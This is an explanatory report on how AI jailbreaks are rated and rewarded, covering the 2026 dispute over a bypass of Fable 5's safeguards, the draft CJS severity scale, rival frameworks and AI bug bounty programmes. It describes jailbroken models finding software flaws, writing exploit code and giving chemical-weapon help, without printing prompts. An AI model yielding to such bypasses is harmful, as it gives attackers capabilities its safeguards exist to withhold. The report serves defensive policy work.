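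On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told US officials about a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called, and that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the company then got 90 minutes' notice to take both models down, with no details of the threat. That evening, the government sent a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The think tank CNAS (2026) says this was the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model.

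The government's case comes mostly from unnamed sources. They told Axios that the bypass gave access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. An official said other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the severity of a bypass depends on how dangerous the model behind the safeguards is, and it would be reckless to wait until someone had drawn out its most dangerous capabilities. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings had convinced officials that more serious jailbreaks were close. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated instead of fixing the problem or pausing access.

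Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) notes that Amazon did not confirm that it had tested Anthropic's models. A spokesman said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models such as Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also found these flaws, and every model tested could produce the exploit code, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

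Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who has advised the US government on export controls. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had tried their technique only on known CVEs and on code in which they had planted flaws. They reported no new flaws in real software. She thought officials had misread the paper, because defenders need AI to find flaws and write tests in this way. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer but, according to an account quoted by Willison, she says the company isn't paying her.

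Amazon has not published its report or the prompts, and officials have not published their assessment of the threat. Outsiders therefore know about the evidence mainly from Anthropic and a reviewer it picked. Two weeks after the order, CNAS still described the severity of the bypass as contested.

### An exam that every model passes

Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the results in Amazon's report were of little use to attackers, but much weaker evidence about what else the same technique could have done. If weaker models can find all the flaws in a test, the test can't show whether a jailbreak also unlocks the abilities that Mythos has and weaker models lack.

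A better test would use flaws that other available models usually miss. The share of the model's advantage that a jailbreak unlocks would then be

*share unlocked = (J − T) ÷ (M − T)*

Here *J* is the number of flaws the jailbroken model finds, *M* is the number the same model finds with no safeguards, and *T* is the number found by the best tool attackers already have. Suppose that out of 100 hard flaws, the unrestricted model finds 50 and the best available tool finds 10. A jailbreak that lets the model find 14 has unlocked a tenth of the model's advantage over the tool, and one that lets it find 46 has unlocked nine tenths. On an easy set where all three find everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so it can't distinguish between these two jailbreaks.

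Anthropic did have another reason to think the bypass was minor. Fable 5's classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin. A jailbreak that works only on requests in the margin unlocks work the model could safely have done anyway. A more serious one unlocks a specific harmful task, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic placed the bypass in the mildest group and described it as a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work.

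That fits the search for known flaws well. It fits the exploit code less well, because Anthropic later listed exploit development among the high-risk uses it expects Fable 5 to block. The code was harmless in that any of the other models could have written it. But the safeguards had let through the kind of output they were supposed to stop, which would have worried an official who didn't yet know about the other models.

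The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so overrating a jailbreak has downsides, including for people who fix software.

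Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was, so they argued about it over the phone while the government had the power to shut the product down. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official who oversaw export controls, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reports.

Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. If every model has jailbreaks, finding one isn't in itself a reason to withdraw a model. The proof doesn't show how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak or whether the resulting answers would be useful.

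### Four scores and a floor

Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders early access to Mythos. It published an early draft of the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), soon after Fable 5 returned. Assessors use it to score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
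| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do as much |
| Breadth | The technique works on many tasks or kinds of target | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try and takes little skill | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

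Two of the axes involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain measures whether the output would help someone who is already good at hacking. Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill at handling AI models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak that takes days of careful prompting but then produces work that would impress a veteran hacker scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

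Wrong answers reduce the capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model reports 100 flaws in a program and only three are real. An expert can check them all and keep the three, but a beginner can't tell which they are, so the attacker still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

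The axis scores are added together unless the capability gain is zero, in which case the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. This makes sense because the other axes describe how far and how fast a gain would spread. A well-known prompt that works every time may embarrass the developer, but it doesn't make anyone more dangerous if it only gets the model to explain an attack from a beginner's textbook.

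Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the axes understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of when to raise it: the jailbreak has already led to something severe, such as the discovery of a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick fix; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unresolved problem.

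A floor is a sensible rule for a company rating its own product, because the company can't calculate a high level and then justify a lower one. But the rule doesn't constrain the four scores. A company that wants a low rating can get one by deciding that the capability gain is zero. Anthropic and the government appear to have disagreed on that judgement in June.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that a huge number of programs use. Companies around the world rushed to fix it after it became public in December 2021.

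If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell when no other tool or model could (as in Anthropic's example), the attacker would have had a way into many organisations that nobody else knew about, so the capability gain would have been large. A model that does exactly the same thing today provides no capability gain, because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw, so the severity level is zero.

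A CJS level describes a jailbreak at a particular time, unlike a CVSS base score, which stays the same after a fix. A level 3 in July may be a level 1 by December because a competitor has released a better model, even if the jailbreak hasn't changed. A level is therefore of little use without a date and a list of the tools the assessor compared.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to ordinary requests. Its classifiers aim to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, but Anthropic treats finding flaws that those models can find as low risk. The same request could therefore change category as soon as another widely available model can easily find the same flaws.

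### A small gain can outweigh a large one

The CJS scale adds its scores, as CVSS does, although expected harm requires multiplication. Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit, and that partly answers the objection. If each score is the logarithm of some quantity, adding the scores is the same as multiplying the quantities:

*log (gain × breadth × ease × reach) = log gain + log breadth + log ease + log reach*

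Adding the scores only works if a point represents the same change in harm on every axis. If a point of capability gain multiplied the harm by ten but a point of discoverability only doubled it, a jailbreak that scored two points higher than another on gain and two lower on discoverability would get the same total but do 25 times as much harm (100 ÷ 4). Anthropic has published no data on how much a point changes the harm, and with so few recorded losses, such data would be hard to collect.

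The rule about zero creates a bigger problem. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and a public jailbreak works on the first try for a wide range of tasks.

| Jailbreak | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public trick, no gain | 0 | not scored | not scored | not scored | CJS-0 |
| Public trick, slight gain | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 of 16 |
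| Secret technique, expert-level gain on a few tasks | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 16 |

The first two rows may be two careful people's ratings of the same jailbreak, only one of whom thinks it saves an attacker a little time. This disagreement moves the jailbreak from the bottom of the scale to 13 points out of 16, far above a technique that gives its user an expert's help.

A public jailbreak may deserve the higher rating, because a small gain for a million people can do more harm than a large gain for one. But one capable group with a secret technique could attack a power grid, which a million people who each save ten minutes could not do. The draft allows the assessor to raise the secret technique's level, but the rating then comes from the assessor's judgement instead of the formula.

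Discoverability scores are also unreliable because a jailbreak scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even though someone else may find it independently. CNAS mentions reports that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release. If they all found similar techniques, a criminal could probably have done so too, and the researchers' silence would have offered little protection.

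### Counting models

Mozilla started 0DIN as a bug bounty programme for AI models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* presents a different framework for scoring jailbreak tactics, also inspired by CVSS. One of its main inputs is "blast radius", or how many models and vendors a tactic affects. Another is retargetability, or how easily someone can adapt the tactic for other purposes.

Retargetability is close to what Anthropic calls breadth, but blast radius has no equivalent among Anthropic's four axes. Neither input measures capability gain. A tactic could rate highly on both without helping anyone do harm, for example if it got ten models from five companies to recite a chemistry textbook and could do the same for physics and biology.

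The two approaches can move a jailbreak's rating in opposite directions. If many models will give an attacker the same help, jailbreaking one of them adds little, so the jailbreak's capability gain on Anthropic's scale is low. 0DIN, however, rates a tactic as more severe if it works on many models.

Both can be right, depending on whether the other models gave the help freely or only because of the same jailbreak. Suppose the five best models all refuse a dangerous request, and then someone finds a technique that breaks all five. Each developer could rate the jailbreak of its own model at zero because attackers can get the same answer from the other four, even though attackers could not get it from any of the five before. To avoid this, assessors have to compare the jailbroken model with what was available before anyone had the technique. Counting affected models, as 0DIN does, is a useful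 check for this case.

The comparison with existing tools gets harder once a jailbreak has been public for months. If nobody has fixed it, the jailbroken model is effectively an existing tool, and a second jailbreak of the same model adds little to what attackers can already do. The developer could then give the second jailbreak a low rating because it had not fixed the first. Anthropic's draft allows assessors to raise the level when a jailbreak has no near-term fix, which would help with the first jailbreak if they did so in time.

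### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes it as similar in style to CVSS. The system grades a jailbreak by its capability gain, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes.

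The Forum is a natural place to agree on a scale because the companies that would use it are members. According to the announcements in Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were involved from 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. OpenAI and Meta were not among the partners Anthropic had named in June. If all six companies used one scale, a government that received reports from two of them could at least compare the numbers. A shared scale would also avoid the outcome Resilient Cyber considers worst, in which every laboratory has its own scale and every regulator invents another.

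Assessors using the same scale can still give different ratings, as they did with the two CVSS scores for EchoLeak. Anthropic's draft describes no trial in which independent assessors rated the same jailbreaks, though such a trial would need few resources. Five teams could each rate 20 old jailbreaks without seeing each other's scores. If they often disagreed about whether the capability gain was zero, the definition would need work before any government relied on it.

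A scale's subject matter also determines which harms it can rank. Anthropic's scale covers only cyber attacks, and the company lists fraud, scams and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets among the topics outside its cyber classifiers. A jailbreak that only helped people write convincing scam messages would presumably fall outside the scale too, yet scams are among the most common harms in the incident databases. A severity scale for fraud would have to work differently, because scammers rarely need expert-level output. They gain mostly from volume, such as being able to hold a thousand conversations at once in good Portuguese.

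### A baseline that moves

Every scale based on capability gain needs a baseline, and choosing one is harder than the Log4Shell example suggests. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this choice an open question that might benefit from common practices across the industry. In a later report on cyber risks, the Forum added that capabilities considered advanced today may become commonplace in defensive work.

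The severity of a jailbreak depends partly on what an attacker could get without it, and open-weight models now provide much of that baseline. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test at the company Scale AI with 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two stayed under 1%. So for many of these requests, an attacker doesn't need to jailbreak a closed model.

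But these percentages measure willingness, and a willing model may still be bad at hacking. To show that a jailbreak adds nothing, an assessor also has to compare the quality of the answers. Anthropic did this for the flaws in Amazon's report. A broad jailbreak would take much more work, because the assessor would have to repeat the comparison for dozens of tasks and might find a large gain on a few of them.

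Oathout and colleagues also recommend scoring the user's request separately from the model's output. Separate scores would have been useful in June, when Moussouris emphasised that the prompts were ordinary defensive requests, while officials seem to have been worried about the output. A harmless-looking request can produce a dangerous answer, and a request for ransomware can produce code that doesn't run. Capability gain depends on the output, but the request affects how the jailbreak can be fixed, because a classifier can hardly block a prompt that thousands of defenders send every day.

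Rating jailbreaks against a moving baseline can also hide a growing danger. Suppose the tools anyone can get become twice as useful to attackers each year, and each new jailbreak only matches them. Every jailbreak would score zero because it adds nothing to the help attackers could already get, even though that help would be 32 times as great after five years.

A jailbreak scale is meant only to help engineers decide which jailbreaks to fix first. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, fixing a jailbreak won't protect anyone, so engineers should work on another one. That is a good reason to use the scale for triage, but also a reason not to use it to judge whether AI-assisted crime is getting worse or whether a developer should release a more capable model.

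### Exploitation and access

None of the four axes measures whether anyone is using a jailbreak to do harm. Resilient Cyber warns that security teams made the mistake of ignoring exploitation when they used CVSS, and cites research suggesting that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than picking at random. CISA replaced CVSS-based deadlines with SSVC, a decision tree, in its directive BOD 26-04. Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak scales to need a similar supplement.

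The CJS scale covers both how much harm a jailbreak could do (capability gain and breadth) and factors that affect how likely attackers are to use it (discoverability and ease of weaponization). Leaving out attack counts would make sense if the scale measured only severity, as distinct from risk. Since it already includes two guesses about likelihood, it seems odd to leave out direct evidence of it.

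In June, Anthropic's example of the most severe class was a jailbreak that someone was actively using to cause devastation in power grids or banks, and it promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes at once in such a case. An assessor could presumably account for exploitation by raising the calculated level, but a separate entry would be clearer than an unexplained CJS-2. There the developer could state whether it had found any use of the jailbreak in its logs, how many accounts were involved, and how far back it had looked (for example, "no use found in 90 days of logs").

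Resilient Cyber also objects that the criteria ignore what the jailbroken model is connected to. This objection would be decisive for prompt injection, because the attacker is after whatever the victim's agent can reach. It has less force for jailbreaks. Someone who jailbreaks Fable 5 for help with hacking uses their own account and brings their own targets, so they mainly gain the model's help. Connections still matter in two situations. If a company has given its chatbot access to customer records, a jailbreak may extract them. The attacker may also run the model as a coding agent that can test an exploit, see why it failed and try again, which makes the help much more valuable. Oathout and colleagues advise testing models in this form. Testing the same model only in a chat window could underestimate the capability gain.

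### Companies rating their own products

A model's developer usually has the best evidence about a jailbreak, because it can compare the jailbroken model with an unrestricted copy and read the logs. But it also has the most to lose from a high rating, particularly after a government has shown that it will take a model off the market.

Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute how severe they are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act at all. This happens even though FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for several developers before release and knows many people at the companies. With a shared scale, a developer would have to say which of the four scores it disputes, but the researcher would still have no one to appeal to.

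Rivals can act as a check, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build their own models and have little reason to favor Anthropic's. But Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, as Axios points out, and competitors might prefer a scale that is lenient toward everyone. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a standards body by early 2027 without government oversight. Such a body could settle disagreements among companies, but not between them and the public.

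Resilient Cyber suggests that OWASP maintain the scale instead, because its membership is wider and its AIVSS already scores flaws in AI agents. The author is a founding member of AIVSS and admits to bias. The other founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency and JP Morgan, but also from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. AIVSS would also need changes to rate jailbreaks, because its ten factors describe what an agent can do rather than what a jailbreak adds.

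Outside tests are a more practical way to check at least part of the rating. Cost estimates like FAR.AI's in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* could replace much of the guesswork in scoring ease and discoverability. They don't measure capability gain. To measure that, testers need domain experts, difficult tasks and preferably the unrestricted model, which only the developer can provide.

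A developer can't always publish a jailbreak, because doing so would make it as discoverable as possible. It could still publish the tasks it used, the tools it compared, the date and the results, and share the prompts only with a government testing centre or an outside laboratory. Anthropic published part of this for Fable 5 when it named the weaker models it had tried. If it had also published the tasks, other researchers could have checked whether any were hard enough to show a gain.

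## What do bug bounty payments say about severity?

Bug bounty payments are a poor guide to severity, because they also depend on what a company wants to know and how hard it is to find out. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a mid-2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that gets its models to answer a set of dangerous biology questions. Anthropic pays nothing for jailbreaks that help with hacking, although a reported jailbreak of this kind led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

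### Which flaws earn money

The rules are often more informative than the amounts because they show which flaws each company accepts as its own problem. Most companies pay for prompt injection only if it harms someone other than the attacker. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes injections that have no security impact on other users. OpenAI (2026) pays when an attacker's text reliably makes a victim's agent leak data or do something harmful. Google excludes prompt injection by itself, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, but it does pay if an injection makes one of its products take a harmful action or leak a user's data, according to the forum post. In 0DIN's *Program Scope*, the criterion is whether the attacker can read data, change it or run code through the app.

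Most public programmes exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic excludes them from its public bounty for security flaws, and OpenAI excludes them from its public safety programme. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them too. Anthropic and OpenAI run private programmes for universal jailbreaks in biology, while 0DIN buys jailbreaks of many companies' models.

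The table gives the latest known terms, mostly from 2026. A dash marks missing information.

| Programme | Pays for | Maximum | Known payments | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security | Flaws in code and infrastructure | — | — | Once Anthropic agrees the timing |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | $55,000 in a similar 2025 challenge | Only with Anthropic's consent |
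| Anthropic, cyber | Nothing, but accepts jailbreaks of Fable 5 | $0 | None | Once both sides agree the timing |
| OpenAI, security | Ordinary security flaws | $100,000 | 417 rewards by spring 2026 | — |
| OpenAI, safety | Injections and other harm through agents | $7,500 | 6 rewards by mid-2026 | — |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | — | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Google, AI | Harmful actions, data leaks, theft of models | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | Over $430,000 by October 2025 | — |
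| Microsoft, Copilot | Security flaws that affect customers | $30,000 | — | Under its coordinated disclosure policy |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, including in language models | $300,000 | $28 million for all kinds of flaw | Under its disclosure policy |
| SpaceXAI | Ordinary security flaws | $20,000 | — | After the company closes the report |
| 0DIN | Jailbreaks, injections, theft of models | $15,000 | — | — |

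The $15,000 from 0DIN is for extracting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. An ordinary jailbreak earns $500 to $1,000.

### Maximums and actual payments

Typical payments are far below the advertised maximums. The first 14 flaws in OpenAI's programme, which opened in April 2023, earned an average of $1,287.50, Fortune (2023) reported. In March 2025, OpenAI raised its top reward for ordinary security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. A year later, DIGIT reported that payments had averaged $590.95 over the previous three months, less than half the 2023 average.

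Serious flaws may have become rarer, or more people may be submitting minor ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* gives the number of rewarded flaws as 409 for March 2026. That is almost double the 209 for March 2025, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which covers harm through agents, has paid out very little. According to the forum post, it had paid six rewards, with an average of $250 over the latest three months. The minimum is $250, so every reward in those months must have been that amount. The post dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it on 25 March 2026. DIGIT had found two rewards averaging $500 in the programme's first few days. If the other four earned the minimum, OpenAI had spent $2,000 on rewards in total. The maximum for a single flaw is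 $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

The forum post's author thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also suggests that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI is reluctant to pay. The entry rules may also matter, because OpenAI asks for injections that work at least half the time. An injection that works on 8.5% of tries, the average for the most vulnerable model in the competition described earlier, would fall well short of that, even though an attacker could send it to thousands of agents. According to the forum post, the detailed rules do allow less reliable attacks with a high impact, but the researcher has to prove that the result wasn't a fluke.

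AI flaws account for a small share of Google's bug bounty payments, which could be misread as evidence that they are rarely serious. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) reports that Google had paid over $430,000 for AI flaws by October 2025, a total that had built up since at least 2023. That is about 2.5% of the more than $17 million Google paid for flaws of every kind in 2025 alone, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

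But in April 2025, Google held an invitation-only event in Tokyo where researchers filed more than 70 reports on AI products and earned over $400,000. If the $430,000 includes that event, nearly all the money came from it, and the total mostly reflects how often Google asks skilled people to look. Google also wasn't paying unusually little for each AI flaw. The Tokyo rewards averaged about $5,700 per report filed, slightly more than at Google's events in Las Vegas ($4,900) and Mexico City ($5,300), though less than half the average at an event on cloud services ($12,300).

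Payments can also rise because flaws have become easier to find. Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest year, compared with $17 million to 344 the year before, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports*. The average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. If AI tools help more people find bugs, a company can spend more on bounties even if its products are no more dangerous.

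### Difficulty and danger

A bounty hunter may work for weeks and find nothing, or find a flaw that someone else has already reported. For a hunter who cares only about money, the lowest price that makes the work worthwhile is roughly

*price = hours of work × value of an hour ÷ probability of being paid*

Suppose researchers value their time at $100 an hour. The smallest bounty that will attract them is the value of the time they would spend divided by their chance of success, regardless of how much harm the flaw could do. If a flaw that lets any customer read strangers' conversations takes two hours to find, with a 50% chance of success, a $400 bounty is enough. If a jailbreak that gets past a company's best filters takes 150 hours, with a 30% chance of success, the company has to offer $50,000, even if the jailbreak only reveals information found in a textbook.

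Companies usually pay more for flaws with greater impact, but difficulty can still affect the payment more than danger does. Dataconomy (2025) describes a flaw in Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Meta's servers didn't properly check who was asking for a stored prompt, so a researcher could get another user's prompt and the chatbot's answer by changing an ID number. Meta paid $10,000. The flaw was in ordinary code rather than the model, and it exposed real people's conversations.

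In February 2025, Anthropic offered twice as much, $20,000, for the first universal jailbreak of a demonstration system it had set up to test new filters. A successful jailbreak there put no customer's data at risk. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and four teams won a total of $55,000. Only one team passed all eight levels with a clearly universal jailbreak. Anthropic had good reason to pay because it could use the results to improve the filters before relying on them.

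The formula can overstate the price a company has to pay, because money isn't the only reason people look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic estimates that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on an earlier test of the same kind of filter, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A single $15,000 prize would have come to less than $5 per hour. Many of the participants presumably took part out of curiosity or for the reputation.

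Rewards for universal jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 in August 2024, and Anthropic (2025) raised this to $25,000 the following May. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology that answered ten questions from a single prompt. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, although the GPT-5.5 challenge had only five questions. Rewards could rise because better filters make jailbreaks harder to find or because more capable models make them more dangerous. Both changes have probably happened, and the size of the reward alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

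### Other influences on the price

Some jailbreaks are cheap because they are plentiful. The $500 to $1,000 that 0DIN pays is not much more than the few hundred dollars that FAR.AI estimated an attacker would spend to find a reliable jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. During the Fable 5 dispute, 0DIN announced that it had 11 working jailbreaks for that model. 0DIN benefits from the impression that jailbreaks are common, and its 11 may have been narrow. But if supply is that large, buyers can pay little for each jailbreak even if some are dangerous.

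Bounties also depend on what other buyers pay. Intelligence agencies and spyware makers buy ways to break into phones, so bounties for those flaws have to compete with those buyers. Meta's *Payout guidelines* offer up to $300,000 for remote code execution in mobile apps, where an attacker runs their own program on someone else's device. They offer up to $5,000 for "prompt smuggling".

This comparison is some evidence that injections are worth less to attackers than phone exploits, which makes sense if an injection only works on people with useful agents. But it compares a technique with a result. The guidelines list prompt smuggling next to access to private user content, which can earn up to $130,000, so a researcher who used an injection to read strangers' messages might qualify for the larger reward.

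The category a company chooses for a flaw can also greatly affect the payment. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 and titled it an "information disclosure vulnerability". For a hacking event in February and March 2026, Microsoft set a normal maximum of $8,000 for critical flaws of that type in Microsoft 365 Copilot, compared with $30,000 for critical code injection. A flaw like EchoLeak would have earned about a quarter of the top reward, unless Microsoft used its discretion to pay more. In the Copilot programme that is still open, an incomplete report earns a tenth of what a complete report on the same flaw would, even though the danger to customers is the same. The difference gives researchers a reason to write good reports.

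### Google's case against paying for jailbreaks

Google wants people to report harmful answers through the feedback button in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that these reports include details Google's safety staff need to diagnose the problem, such as the model version and the user's context. They add that fixing it requires long-term training across the whole model. Bounty programmes, by contrast, are designed for flaws that an engineer can reproduce and fix one at a time.

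Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some jailbreaks don't need such slow fixes, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given only a few examples. They also tried Google's feedback tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and has nowhere to describe how the jailbreak works. Google has a separate form for reporting illegal content, but warns there that it may take no action.

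Google's argument is convincing for a single offensive answer. If it paid for each one, its staff would get more reports than they could handle, and fixing one answer wouldn't prevent the next. The argument is much weaker for a universal jailbreak, where the method matters more than any particular answer. Anthropic, for example, had a new classifier for the Fable 5 bypass in place within three weeks of Amazon's report, although the classifier also increased the number of harmless requests that were blocked.

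A better reason to exclude mild jailbreaks is that they add little to what people can already do. Google's October 2023 rules ruled out payment for harm that was already possible with other tools, such as a harmful answer that anyone could find online (Google, 2023). OpenAI likewise excludes jailbreaks that return information people can easily find with a search engine. Both rules are early, simple tests of whether a jailbreak gives people new capabilities. They justify paying nothing for a rude poem, but not for a jailbreak that provides expert help with a weapon.

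If a company excludes all jailbreaks from its bounty programme, it pays nothing for either a dangerous one or a trivial one. xAI's programme pays up to $20,000, but the company directs reports of jailbreaks and prompt injection to a safety email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This doesn't prove that xAI ignored the problem, but the lack of a payment clearly isn't evidence of how severe the jailbreak was.

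### Secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep jailbreaks secret for a time. If a researcher publishes a working prompt before the developer has blocked it, anyone can use it. In biology, the answers that prove a jailbreak works may themselves be dangerous. A technique may also still work on other companies' models after one company has fixed it, so some details could need protection for longer.

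The non-disclosure agreements are broader than these reasons require. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic forbids participants in its private programme to disclose any jailbreak without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. Neither agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn a second company whose models have the same flaw. This conflicts with Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for ordinary security flaws, in which the company asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected AI company.

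The agreements also discourage some people from taking part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Moussouris, the reviewer in the Fable 5 dispute, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. Writing about such agreements in cybersecurity, she asks why anyone would sign one just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements should keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or had a reasonable time to do so. They also want exceptions for warning governments and other affected companies. Outsiders could then learn that a serious jailbreak had existed without seeing the most dangerous details.

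Anthropic already accepts similar terms for hacking. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks of the model on the bounty platform HackerOne. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the findings once both sides agree on timing, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic needed to show the government that it had a credible process. Anthropic may also consider biology answers more dangerous to release than hacking ones. Researchers have to choose between a paid programme with strict secrecy and an unpaid one that lets them publish. Cyber reports go through the unpaid one, so Anthropic's payment amounts don't reflect them.

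### Who grades a report?

The company that receives a report usually decides how severe the flaw is, and therefore how much to pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the criteria are often secret and vary so much that one developer may barely react to a jailbreak that another would put in its top category. Developers also have reasons to reject a jailbreak or call it minor, because they like to announce that their models withstood outside testing and because a written record of a serious flaw could help someone sue them.

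These incentives are real, but they don't show how often companies underrate reports. Companies also have a reason to be fair to researchers they want to hear from again. Some are also more open about severity. Microsoft publishes its severity categories for AI systems, xAI asks researchers to include a CVSS rating, and Anthropic has published its draft scale for cyber jailbreaks. The complaint about secrecy applies best to the biology programmes, where a developer has good reason to hide the exact test questions but could still publish the general criteria.

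Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals, and companies to publish how often they overrule those experts. In the longer term, they propose a clearing house that would receive jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard and warn all affected companies. It would also publish how many jailbreaks it received, how serious they were and how long companies took to fix them.

Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the reporting and repair of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the center. The tool is at an early stage, and AI companies can choose not to cooperate. If many people use it, outsiders could count reports without relying on each company's bounty records, though the count would still depend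 on how many people looked for flaws.

### From a payment to a loss

When a company pays for a flaw, it has usually confirmed that the flaw is real, which many press reports can't do. But the payment doesn't show whether an attacker had found the flaw first. Meta paid $10,000 for the Meta AI flaw, but PhoneArena reports that the company found no evidence of malicious use, so there was no known harm. A successful programme may have high payments and low losses, because researchers find the worst flaws before criminals do.

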